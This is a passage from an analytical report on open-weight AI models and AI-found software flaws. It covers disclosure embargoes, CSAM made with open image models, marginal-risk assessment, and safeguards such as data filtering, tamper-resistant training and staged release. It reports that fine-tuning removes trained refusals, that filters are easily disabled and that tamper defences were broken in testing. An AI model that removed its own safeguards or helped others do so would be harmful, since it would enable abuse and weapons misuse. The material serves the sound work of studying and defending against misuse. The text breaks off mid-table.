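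The emergency also led people to look for related flaws. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another one became public two days after the release. PHP's developers judged an attack unlikely because it required an unusual configuration. They advised users to switch off the affected feature and left the fix for the next regular release. On 19 November, four weeks after the emergency, that release was still in preparation.

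*The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) blames the disaster on dependence on a few volunteers working in their free time. A shortage of people was part of the problem, and the Foundation says that only its funding let several people work on the repair full time. But more money alone would not have settled the disagreement over which repair to choose. The security team is now changing its process so that it can decide by majority. The Foundation also hired two people between July and September to help with reports and make PHP harder to attack. Since 1 July, the security team has published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

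### Are attackers getting faster?

Outsiders may react to a public repair within minutes. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported that a website began receiving requests that tried to reach files outside its public folders about ten minutes after a patch was shared for discussion (Willison, 2026). Websites often receive such requests, so the timing may have been a coincidence. His own experiment is more convincing. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his finding that AI agents could work out the attack from only a rough idea of the flaw. In the past, the patch gap helped only attackers with the skill to understand the repair, but a model can now supply much of that skill.

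So far, attackers are known to have exploited few of the flaws found with AI's help. VulnCheck identified 1,061 of these flaws and could confirm attacks on only 14 (1.3%), about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. The number of flaws that attackers were known to use grew by 10% over the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%.

Attackers did get faster, though. The median time between publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's figures also end before the PHP emergency, and evidence of an attack often appears long after the attack itself. The figures are a good reason to doubt predictions of immediate disaster, but they don't show that a project can safely delay fixing a serious flaw.

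### Should projects still keep flaws secret?

The Linux kernel's developers already treat bugs found with AI as public, and maintainers of other projects are debating whether to follow. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that processes were "bursting at the seams" under the volume of reports (Stanley, 2026). A day earlier in the discussion, Stanley (2026) had been tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that AI had found, and to stop handling such flaws in private. Bachmeyer (2026), in the same discussion, goes further, wanting projects to refuse embargoes for them. Several groups had reported the same flaw while the first report was still secret, and an attacker with a similar model could have found it too.

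The argument against embargoes is strongest when the flaw is easy to fix. If secrecy adds a week to a fix that takes an hour, users are exposed for an extra week to anyone else who has found the flaw. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Allard, 2026) argues that AI changes little, because embargoes "have always been a very poor idea".

But publishing everything burdens the people who install the repairs. Greg (2026) replied to Stanley that dropping an embargo neither reduces the workload nor gets a fix installed. It can turn an ordinary update into an emergency that interrupts other work. Organisations can respond to a few emergencies a year, but not to one every day.

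The PHP flaw is a difficult case for both sides. At least three groups had found it by late August, so it was reasonable to worry that attackers had too. But the developers had no good fix yet, and the settings they later recommended could only reduce the danger. Announcing the flaw in August would have left most of the web exposed for weeks. Secrecy was probably right while the developers worked on the fix. The case against it became stronger once some distributors had the finished fix and ordinary users did not.

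### Who gets the repair first?

Several companies now offer to find or repair flaws before the public hears about them. Saini compares the main programmes from the spring and summer of 2026:

| Programme | What it offers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chainguard's Athena | Pooled findings and early repairs | Coalition members and Chainguard's customers |
| IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell | Repairs adapted to the older versions that companies already use | Subscribers, with the highest tier initially only for financial companies |
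| OpenAI's Daybreak | AI models for finding and testing flaws | Defenders whom OpenAI approves for the more powerful tools |

A bank can't always install the newest version of a component, because it may break other software, so Lightwell adds the repair to the version the bank already has. Athena combines duplicate findings from different members, which could spare maintainers from reading the same report several times. Saini accepts that the case for early private repairs is "not obviously wrong", given the patch gap.

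The objection is that paying customers become safer first, although everyone depends on the same free software. A small charity that runs an open-source program may have to wait for a fix that a large bank already has. If the private fix leaks, or an attacker buys access to it, the charity is in more danger than before.

Chainguard's *Follow the money* argues that nobody is less protected because someone else paid. Anyone who reports a flaw without conditions pays nothing, and neither do partners that can block attacks across a whole network. Chainguard charges those who want a longer embargo or control over who is told about the flaw, which gives them a reason to allow earlier publication. It promises that all customers receive protection when a flaw becomes public, and that paying contributors get earlier protection only for flaws they found themselves. Saini describes broader early access,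 in which members receive patched versions before public disclosure.

Charging for secrecy is a sensible incentive, but the promise that nobody loses is hard to believe after the PHP emergency. Chainguard's early release gave its own users a repair, but it also gave attackers something to study. Broadcom (2026), which also sells secured copies of open-source software, waited for PHP's developers to publish. Its paying customers received the repaired versions within an hour, and it released free versions the same afternoon. This still put customers first by a few hours, but it didn't expose everybody else before the official repair was available.

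Red Hat promises to send its fixes back to the original projects, and Chainguard says it does the same. Saini proposes testing such promises by measuring the time between members receiving a repair and the public project receiving it, and the share of findings that lead to a repair in the public code. None of the companies publishes either figure. Three weeks after its launch, Athena reported that it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, but that number could grow without any improvement to the public code.

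An open project can also give users early warning for free. In May, maintainers of Wasmtime, a program that runs code inside a protected environment, discussed a private mailing list for anyone who plausibly uses it in a live service. Wingo, Schneidereit and Fallin (2026) considered inviting users to join through the project's public security notices. Small companies could then prepare for a fix at the same time as large ones. But each new member could leak the warning, and the maintainers would have to decide which applicants had believable reasons for joining.

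## How does openness help people who want to cause harm?

Attackers could threaten PHP only because its code contained a mistake, but people can often misuse an AI model without exploiting a mistake. The model may already be able to write a scam or draw an abusive picture, and only its developer's safeguards prevent it from doing so. Anyone who downloads the weights can decide which of those safeguards to keep.

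### What a harmful user gains

The company that hosts a closed model can require an account, watch for abuse, ban users and give evidence to the police. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer needs no account, and nobody else sees their requests. Filters around the model do little to stop such a user because they are separate programs, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls "trivial" to disable.

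A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so a user can't leave them out, but fine-tuning can weaken them. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals, so a well-meaning developer may accidentally weaken them and publish a version that is less safe than the original. Once a weakened version is public, other people can use it without knowing how to weaken a model themselves.

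A private copy of a model also makes the output harder to trace. A host can add a hidden mark to every picture its model produces, but people who run the model themselves can leave the mark out. Platforms and police then have more trouble telling a fake from a photograph.

Safeguards on closed models can fail too. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which skilled attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But the host of a closed model can notice the failed attempts and shut down the account. For a determined criminal, the main attraction of an open model may be the lower risk of getting caught.

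### AI-made images of child abuse

The best-documented misuse of open models is the production of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 6,310 AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times the previous year's. Where the IWF recorded age and gender, 98% of the images showed girls.

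The trend is less steady over a longer period. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 date from 2025. Of the roughly 7,000 from 2024, only 13 were videos. The number of images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again, while the number of videos increased from 13 to 3,443.

The IWF warns that its totals depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports. Its analysts also think some offenders switched from still images to videos, perhaps because developers released several open video models in 2025. The figures are good evidence of a serious problem, but they don't measure its growth precisely.

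IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. In some dark web communities, members advise each other not to use cloud-based models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban people who try. They fear the companies keep records that could identify them. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring influences which models offenders use, because they give it as their reason for avoiding hosted ones. However, members of these forums may be more careful than other offenders.

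The IWF found 202 custom models on one forum in December 2025, and some could produce likenesses of known victims. It also describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained freely available models on those photographs, so they can keep producing new images of her as a child.

Bengio and colleagues and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* both describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM. The latter cites the IWF as one of its sources, so it is not fully independent confirmation. The IWF's totals also don't separate images by type of model, and offenders can often remove the data that would identify it. The claim is believable, but it rests on specialists' observations rather than a count.

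Hosted services also contribute to the harm. In 2025 the IWF found AI companion sites that offered conversations with simulated child characters and could generate criminal images alongside them. Members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. The operator of such a site may be using an open model, which would let its customers benefit from the open weights without downloading anything.

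### Altered language models

People have also altered language models to make them more useful for crime. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and cites research that found versions trained for malicious tasks.

The number of altered models is a poor measure of the harm they cause. One popular model may do more damage than a thousand that nobody downloads, and some people want a model without refusals for legitimate work. Hugging Face's security staff, for example, needed one to analyse an attack when closed tools refused. The number does show that removing safeguards is common, so someone who wants to cause harm can probably find a model whose safeguards have already been removed.

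Criminal cases involving open and closed models are hard to compare because the two kinds of model leave different evidence. A company that hosts a closed model can find misuse in its records and publish the case. If a criminal runs an open model on a home computer, there may be no evidence unless the police seize it. Public reports therefore probably understate the misuse of open models compared with closed ones.

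### Do larger models carry more risk?

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much more dangerous open models become without their safeguards. They tested two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and estimated each model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying two numbers:

score = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related subjects, such as biology, that the model answers correctly. These questions are mostly harmless. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. A model that knows a lot but always refuses scores zero, as does one that always complies but knows nothing.

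On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Without safeguards, compliance reached as much as 95%. Using 5% and 95% for both sizes gives a rough idea of the result:

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
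|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Score with safeguards (5% compliance) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Score without safeguards (95% compliance) | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The difference between the two scores, which Dombrowski and colleagues call the safety gap, grows from about 0.5 to almost 0.8. With safeguards in place, the two models look about equally safe. A developer that tests only with safeguards in place could therefore miss most of the added risk from a larger model. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the safeguards had hidden the model's knowledge without reducing it.

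The scores are useful for comparing models, but they aren't probabilities of harm. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that guessed every answer and never refused would still score about 0.25. The calculation also assumes that a model is as good at dangerous tasks as at harmless questions on similar subjects. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overstate the danger and that two model families are too few to establish a general rule.

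Both families are now old, but the result matters more as open models improve. Bengio and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and catching up. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind. If this continues, within about a year people will be able to download models with most of the abilities of today's best closed models and use them without the monitoring that closed models have.

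The largest open models are also the hardest to misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. The Safety Gap Toolkit could not remove the safeguards from the largest Llama model on a machine with eight data-centre chips, so the researchers had to write a separate procedure. This difficulty offers some protection against a lone criminal, but the protection will weaken if smaller models become as capable.

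### Biology and cyber attacks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. But a model can do well on written tests without making a beginner competent in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory performance directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

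The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models as well as the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks:

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
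|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a beginner would find hard to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

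But AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, while a very large one is unlikely for beginners using those models.

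All the models in the trial were closed. Participants could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available near the end. The companies' safety classifiers were off, which made the conditions closer to those of an open model without filters. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, some should have reached a similar level by the summer of 2026. The result is therefore relevant to open models, but it doesn't cover the more capable ones released since. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, or about obtaining materials and equipment, which the trial provided. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

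There is less evidence about how open weights affect cyber attacks. The Safety Gap Toolkit includes 516 questions to test whether models will help with such attacks, but answering a question is much easier than breaking into a defended network. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws doesn't show which models the attackers used, if any. AI has made flaws easier to find, but that could increase attacks even if every capable model were closed.

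### The marginal-risk test

Somebody who misused an open model might have done the same harm in another way, so the misuse alone doesn't show that openness added to the harm. Suppose people make 1,000 fake sexual images with an open model in a year, and would have made 700 of them anyway with photo-editing software or a closed service. The model's marginal risk is the other 300. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for estimating marginal risk, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it in six steps.

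The first step is to specify the threat, including who the attacker is and what they want to do. The second is to work out how much risk there would be without open models, and the third is to identify which defences already exist. The fourth is to look for evidence of the risk that the open model adds. The fifth is to judge how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and the last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

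This is how the steps might apply to sexual images of real people and to help with a biological weapon:

| Step | Sexual images of real people | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | A teenager makes a fake nude picture of a classmate | A beginner tries to produce a dangerous virus |
| 2. Risk without open models | Photo editing, or a closed service with weak safeguards | Websites, videos, textbooks and closed models |
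| 3. Existing defences | Laws, schools, and services that block reported images | Difficulty of laboratory work, controls on materials, and public health systems |
| 4. What an open model adds | Fast, realistic pictures with no refusals or records | Advice with no refusals or records |
| 5. Difficulty of defence | High, because a new picture can spread before anyone reports it | High after an outbreak, lower while the attacker still needs materials |
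| 6. Main uncertainty | How many pictures come from open models | How much newer models help, especially people with some training |

Fake sexual images are already causing harm. In 2024, groups in South Korea used the messaging service Telegram to circulate thousands of fake images of people from more than 200 schools, universities and even the military. According to the IWF, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. In the UK, children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software, so the figure isn't a count of AI images or of images from open models.

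The answer also depends on the threat in the first step. An offender on a dark web forum probably gains a lot from an open model, since these forums warn against hosted models. The teenager probably uses a simple "nudify" app and never downloads a model. In that case, the marginal risk of open weights depends on whether the developer could have built the app without them. A survey of the models behind such apps would help settle this, but the IWF's figures can't.

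Hong and colleagues' trial provides part of the evidence that the fourth step requires for a biological weapon, but it compares AI with the internet rather than an open model with a closed one. If AI as a whole gives beginners only a modest benefit, open weights can't add more than that over a well-guarded closed model of the same ability. But the trial can't set such a limit for newer models or more experienced users.

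The two answers differ mainly because of what the model produces. A fake sexual image can harm its victim as soon as somebody shares it, while advice about a virus can do harm only after someone has completed many difficult steps. The marginal risk of open image models is therefore probably substantial already. The marginal biological risk from beginners using models of mid-2025 quality was probably small.

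A small marginal risk can be unacceptable if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1.0 to 1.4 in 10,000. That increase would cause an average of 40 more deaths a year, although most years would have no such attack. A trial with 153 people could never detect such a change. Because the possible harm is so large, governments may reasonably demand stronger evidence of safety for biology than for most other uses.

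In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to determine the marginal risk of open models for cyber attacks or biological weapons, and they reasonably called for better research. But the lack of evidence doesn't show that the risk is low, and until the research exists, someone still has to decide whether to publish a model.

The test also has a weakness when developers apply it to successive releases. If each new model adds only 7% to the risk from the models already available, every release may look acceptable, but after ten releases the risk has almost doubled. Comparing each release with a fixed starting point, as well as with the latest rival, would reveal the cumulative increase.

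### Does the comparison with security tools hold?

One reply to these worries is the consensus, reported by the US agency CISA, that open security tools help defenders more than attackers. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, the CISA officials Cable and Black add that attackers will often get such tools whether or not anyone publishes them. They cite no measurements for the consensus, but it reflects decades of experience.

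Cable and Black also separate harms that the person running a model wants from harms that person is trying to avoid. A hospital that runs an open model wants to find its flaws, so outside scrutiny can help. A criminal wants the harmful output and will remove whatever prevents it. They accept that malicious users will inevitably get around many protections, and recommend other defences, such as writing software that is harder to attack.

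Even for well-intentioned users, open AI models are not fully comparable to open-source software. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that CISA now tells organisations to judge "open source" AI differently from open-source software. CISA says they should treat a model like proprietary software of uncertain origin if they can't see enough of its training data and process.

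The argument from security tools works best for cyber attacks. A program that finds a weakness in a network is useful to both attackers and defenders, but the network's owner can use it to fix the weakness permanently. An open AI model can help in the same way, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in. But if a model finds flaws much faster than maintainers can fix them, as Anthropic's ledger suggests, giving it to everyone may help attackers more until the maintainers catch up.

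People who make fake sexual images need different tools from the people trying to stop them. A girl whose classmates have made a fake picture of her needs someone to detect it, remove it and deal with the people responsible. She can't protect herself by running the same image model. Developers can publish detection and review tools like those from ROOST without publishing an image generator, so the benefits of open safety tools are not a good argument for releasing the generator.

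Biology falls somewhere in between. Open models may help researchers develop vaccines and treatments, including researchers who can't afford a closed service or can't send it their data. But defenders can't protect people from a disease as quickly as programmers can fix a server. Even if a model helps attackers and defenders equally, an attacker may be able to act months before a new vaccine is ready.

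The argument that attackers will get the tools anyway is also weaker for AI than for a small security program. Few groups can train a leading model from scratch, and some forums warn members away from hosted models, so a closed service is not an equal substitute for every criminal. The argument is stronger once a comparable model is public, because nobody can recall all the copies. It can then justify releasing another model of similar ability, but not one that is considerably more useful to criminals than anything they can already download.

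## Which safeguards work once a model's weights are public?

Someone who downloads a model controls its weights, the program that runs it and the instructions it receives. A safeguard against deliberate misuse has to work despite that control, and most of the measures that protect closed models don't.

Separate filters don't work once a model's weights are public, because a criminal can run the model without them. Usage terms also fail against someone the developer can't identify, since a ban on bypassing safeguards, like the one in Ergo's licence, only deters people with something to lose in court. Tse and colleagues add that such restrictions don't reliably carry over when people upload altered versions of a model.

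Other measures have a better chance, either because they are part of the weights or because the developer acts before the weights are public:

| Measure | What a determined user can do about it |
|---|---|
| Separate filter | Leave it out |
| Usage terms | Ignore them |
| Trained refusals | Remove them with further training |
| Training data without dangerous material | Try to teach the model what it lacks |
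| Training to resist tampering | Remove the protection with more effort, though researchers disagree about how much more |
| Testing the model as an attacker might alter it | Nothing, if the developer acts on the result before release |
| Staged release | Wait until the weights are public |
| Marks for tracing copies | Often erase them |

Filters are still worth publishing with a model, because most users aren't trying to get around them. A company that builds a homework helper wants it to refuse dangerous requests and has no reason to remove a filter that helps. Tse and colleagues write that filters also discourage unskilled attackers and give downstream developers a starting point for their own protections.

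### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Fine-tuning can quickly restore a behaviour that a developer has only suppressed, because the knowledge behind it is still in the weights. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it, which takes more data and computing power.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They wanted the models to know little about biological threats but to be otherwise normal. Their filter first searched every document for a list of technical terms and let through those with fewer than two, which was more than 90% of them. A small classifier then sorted the rest into dangerous documents and ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every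 flagged document, about 8% of the main collection, including a lot of harmless science.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biological threats. On one version of the test they did no better than guessing, but filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models, as an attacker might, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to these threats. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights), more than ten times as long as models with the best protections that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which can accidentally weaken other safeguards, did not restore the knowledge.

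The attack's 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so computing power would not stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of finding good training material might. The fairly harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous one would require rarer expertise. But they don't know how much material an attacker would need. The safeguard also conflicts with complete openness, since the removed documents are just what an attacker would want, and O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private.

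A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody supplies with the question, such as a scientific paper. Adding a method that scrambles how the model processes such material helped prevent this. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the paper can read it without the model, which is true of an expert, but a beginner may need the model to explain it.

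OpenAI had less success with its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data. The researchers expected gpt-oss to know less biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, but the two did about equally well.

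The results conflict less than they seem to. A model trained on only half of the biology texts can still learn most of the facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject altogether. They also compared models that differed mainly in their training data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways. The gpt-oss result is a good reason not to rely on modest reductions, but it provides little evidence of how well thorough filtering works.

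Whether filtering works on much larger models is less certain. GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, has 753 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and compared removing individual words and phrases with removing whole documents. The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. When words and phrases were removed from its training data, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is somewhat encouraging, but that trend can't safely be extended from 1.8 billion parameters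 to 753 billion.

Developers may be able to go beyond filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text while regularly adjusting the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical writing. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the medical knowledge as after filtering alone. Their model had 1 billion parameters, so the same doubt about size applies.

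According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering training data seems to stop a model from learning whole fields of science, but not simple tendencies such as writing insults, which it can pick up almost anywhere. Filtering is particularly awkward for cyber attacks, because removing the relevant knowledge would also make the model less useful to defenders.

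### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to protect a finished model. In one approach, the developer imitates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the weights so that the attack works less well, and repeats this many times. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported that a method of this kind withstood many attacks that defeated earlier safeguards, and called the problem "tractable". It also warned that the protection varied with the type of attack and with which attacks the developer had imitated.

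Later tests by other researchers justified the warning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while outside testers find that even the best fail after several hundred. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had specially protected. They adjusted each attack to the model, as a patient attacker would. They were able to make every model comply with harmful requests, and each model kept most of its general ability.

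*TamperBench* mainly tested whether models kept refusing, so it does not refute the results on data filtering. It is still a reason for caution, because the 10,000-step figure also comes from the people who built the defence. Rathi and Radford separately found filtering ten times as robust as a leading method for removing knowledge after training, which gives the results some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the real-world effectiveness of all these techniques as a key gap in the evidence.

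### Testing the model that an attacker could make

The Safety Gap Toolkit showed that tests of a model with its safeguards in place can miss much of the danger. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it outscored human experts.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create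 a known threat. It also wanted to know whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High". OpenAI had already placed its closed model o3 below that level, and the altered model scored lower than o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. On most of the tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore published the weights.

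This test was much more demanding than checking for refusals, but it had weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They may also have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss itself, because an attacker might find a better method than OpenAI did. OpenAI was also evaluating its own model, although the nonprofit SecureBio took part in some of the biology testing.

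Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar process for Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models that the company released in 2026. The company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and gave four outside organisations early access. Among these, FAR.AI tested for assistance with weapons and cyber attacks, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that the models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

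Such a test protects people only if a bad result can stop the release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were public, even with safeguards. The developer can best protect people from misuse of such a model by keeping its weights private.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer who isn't sure whether to release a model's weights can open the model gradually. Thinking Machines suggests first giving defenders access through the company's servers, so that they can repair their systems. Approved defenders might then fine-tune the model there, and approved researchers might examine its internal workings. The public could use a monitored version before anyone can download the weights. At each stage until the weights are released, the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access.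 Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service, so it would benefit commercially if hosted fine-tuning became a common stage of release, but the safety argument for that stage is sound.

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 54.4% on a test of exploiting flaws, up from 24.4% for its predecessor. A researcher at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

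Two weeks is enough time to test a model, but hardly enough for others to prepare for its release. On the day of the announcement, Z.AI published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Maintainers can need two weeks to patch a single serious flaw, and users take longer to install the patch. Unless Z.AI had reported most of the flaws well in advance, many were probably still unpatched when the weights came out.

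The danger may have been smaller than the scores suggest. In July, American and British government testers had examined Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model. It never managed the most serious kind of attack in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models, without their safeguards, managed it in an average of 20. But this is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the test where Kimi K3 scored only 32.2%.

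In principle, a developer could also publish most of a model while keeping a few layers on its own servers. Users would have to connect to those servers for every answer, which is slow, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Researchers don't yet know how hard that would be for a large model.

### Tracing where a model spreads

A developer may still want to know where copies of a model go after its weights are released. One method is to plant a mark in the weights, for example by training the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt. Another is to compare the weights of two models to see whether one was derived from the other. Tracing could help show which models the makers of "nudify" apps use.

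Ordinary changes to a model, such as fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another, can erase the marks currently used to trace it. Comparing weights works better for a single pair of models than for a large collection. Charting how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. An investigator usually also needs a copy of the suspect model's weights, which someone running it at home will not provide. Tracing is therefore more useful for studying how models spread, and for finding the source of a harmful version on a public site, than for catching a careful criminal.

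Related methods might one day let a developer prove how it trained a model, including that it left out certain data. Outsiders could then check a claim about filtering without seeing the dangerous documents. Such proofs still require far too much computation for a large model.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework for deciding whether to release a model's weights. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions together. The deployment environment is where people run the model and who oversees them. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, from a criminal to a careless engineer. Enabling capability means the abilities that make a particular harm possible. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. A model crosses the threshold for unacceptable risk when the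 first three dimensions combined exceed society's resilience.

Publishing the weights makes the first three dimensions worse. People can run the model anywhere without supervision, and everyone who wants to misuse it gets access at once. Developers also have to account for abilities that a well-funded group could add by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Openness may improve the fourth dimension by helping defenders, but only if they adapt faster than attackers.

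The result places a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can publish a green model's weights with ordinary precautions. A yellow model needs restricted or staged release, and a red one has to wait for a new evaluation. If a model turns out to be red after its release, nobody can recall it, and others have to limit the damage.

The framework calls for an overall judgement and has no numerical thresholds, so two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed it. It doesn't settle who is responsible when somebody alters a model and causes harm, or how a developer should monitor copies it can't see. It leaves out the risk of humans losing control of AI, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

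Tse and colleagues say that the right decision depends on the resilience of the society receiving the model, but published weights reach every country on the same day. A developer that judges by the defences of a rich country with good hospitals and security teams may underestimate the danger elsewhere. Z.AI also has a stake in the framework, which uses the company's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice.

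### One test result, two decisions

Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 tasks that involve writing a working attack on a piece of software. With its safeguards on, the model refuses most of them and completes 5. Without its refusals, it completes 50, and after the developer's testers train it further, it completes 60. The best model already available for download completes 30 after the same treatment. These numbers are invented, but the differences resemble those in the tests of gpt-oss and GLM-5.3.

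| | Closed release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant score | 5, plus whatever users gain by tricking the model | 60 |
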